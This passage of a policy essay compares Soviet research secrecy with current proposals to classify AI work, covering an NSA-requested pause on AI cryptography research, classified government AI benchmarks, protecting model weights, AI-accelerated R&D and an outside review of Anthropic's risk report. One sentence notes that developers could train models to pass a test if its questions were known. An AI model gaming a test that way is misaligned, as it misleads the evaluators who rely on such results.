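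Withholding these results seems much easier to defend than most Soviet secrecy. Soviet reviewers could hardly have foreseen how Petr Ufimtsev's book would be used, but a cryptographer can usually tell whether an attack would work on a code that banks or governments use. It is therefore possible to withhold a few dangerous results and publish the rest. The secrecy can also end once organisations have replaced the weak codes. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

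The government also keeps parts of its AI testing secret. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) describes a plan for the White House to test the hacking abilities of advanced models with classified benchmarks. According to Semafor, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and the White House does not plan to publish the details. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covered. The government released 132 pages of records after a lawsuit, but they cleared things up only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

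These secrets concern tests, so they needn't slow research much. Developers could train their models to pass a test if they knew its questions, which is a good reason to hide them, but there is less reason to hide which models must take it. A small AI company that cannot read the framework may become as overcautious as the Soviet authors who could not read Glavlit's list.

### Clearances for code-breaking

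The nearest thing to a current proposal to classify AI research comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government and protects its communications. According to a Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which cites two anonymous sources, the NSA was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry doing sensitive cryptography work. It also wanted to see significant findings first and to limit how commercial users could use AI in cryptography. The NSA had shown its proposals to AI companies, but Reuters could not find out whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

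Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, according to the same sources. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to make these decisions. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts thought controls on the research would hurt national security.

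A pause holds back research much more than classification does, because it stops everyone, while classification lets people with clearances keep working, as American fusion researchers did in the 1950s. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate applied to code-breaking, and the Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects Chinese laboratories to need about 12 months to make the same discoveries, in which case the pause would have used up only about a sixth. He thinks halting the work gains between a few months and a year or two, but leaves people not knowing which codes will fail, or when.

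The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". This is surely true over a long enough period. Outsiders rediscovered GCHQ's secret encryption method within a few years, for example. But a government might need only enough time to replace its weak codes, in which case even a one-year delay could be valuable.

The proposals would also limit who can do the research. American AI companies employ experts from around the world and would have to seek exemptions for the foreign ones or give their work to Americans. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might find their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The government often requires clearances from contractors who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

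A few people want to go further. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Miyazono, who says he will believe that Washington understands AI when it requires clearances for any research on making AI more capable. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says officials once told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI. His account is the only evidence for this, but if it is accurate, the officials saw Cold War secrecy as a precedent to follow.

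Some people favour clearances because they think AI is advancing too fast to be safe, not because they want to stay ahead of China. They might welcome a 15% slowdown, so for them the Soviet evidence that secrecy slows research is an argument for classification.

Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule would not have to make anything public, and it would reduce one of the worst risks of Soviet secrecy, that a country's leaders do not know what its own laboratories are doing.

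### How AI laboratories differ from Soviet institutes

Private companies do most of the leading AI research in the United States, and they already hide their methods from one another. Classification would therefore reduce exchange less than in an open science such as astronomy, and would slow the country's own research less. But it would be harder to keep rivals from borrowing, because companies have to sell their models to earn money. Rivals can buy access to a model, study how it behaves and train their own on its answers, much as Soviet engineers learned what they needed from IBM's manuals. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* suggests that governments could protect military secrets by controlling only the last steps of production and leaving the rest to private industry. That would preserve most of the exchange, but rivals could still take most of the ideas.

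Training a leading model requires enormous numbers of specialised chips, which a spy can't steal by copying files. If progress came mostly from buying more chips, keeping research secret would do little harm to the leading country and withhold little from its rivals. But better methods also matter, especially to a country short of chips, because they let it do more with the chips it has. The large computing budgets therefore reduce the harm that secrecy does to the leader, but secrecy still withholds something useful from its rivals.

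A Soviet engineer who left a closed city could lose a good flat, whereas AI researchers change jobs easily. They take with them practical knowledge that papers leave out, including which methods failed. This helps spread good ideas among American companies, and a clearance system would interfere with it. Clearances would also exclude some foreign researchers, while Soviet institutes had hardly any foreigners to lose. More than a third of American Nobel laureates in Marshak's time were naturalised citizens, many of whom had come partly for the freedom of American science. People who change jobs may also take secrets to a rival country. On balance, though, because AI researchers move so easily, classification would probably do more harm than it did in the Soviet Union, where engineers already found it hard to change jobs.

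The best reason for stronger security is that files are easy to copy. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviet Union needed years to make the plutonium. Anyone who stole a model's weights and had enough chips could run it almost at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes what it would take to stop the most capable state spies, whose organisations can assign more than 1,000 people to a single target for years. If such spies succeed anyway, a country suffers all the harm of secrecy and gets little benefit from it.

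But weights are much easier to separate from research than a bomb design was. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded machines and still let its researchers discuss how they trained it. Teller wrote in 1982 that a secret someone can give away in a few sentences will not last long, while complicated know-how is fairly easy to protect. A model's weights are too large to give away in conversation, but the idea behind a better training method may take only a minute to explain. Guarding the weights should therefore hinder research less, and protect more, than forbidding people to talk.

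Using AI systems to do research is the newest difference and the hardest to judge. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. An AI system does not need months of vetting, and a company can give a thousand copies of it the same secret report in a moment. Compartments might therefore slow such research much less than they slowed Soviet engineers, provided that the rules let the AI systems see the material. If each advance also makes the next one faster, the harm from secrecy and the loss to a rival will both grow over time, and small mistakes about either could matter a great deal.

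Secrecy does less harm where tests quickly expose mistakes, as they did with the first Soviet rockets. Many of the tasks that AI does best have clear answers, so a company working in secret would soon notice most of its errors. It is much harder to test whether a powerful model is safe, so outside critics are more valuable there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR reached this view after Anthropic showed it a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. Anthropic could keep this material from competitors and still let an outside critic examine it.
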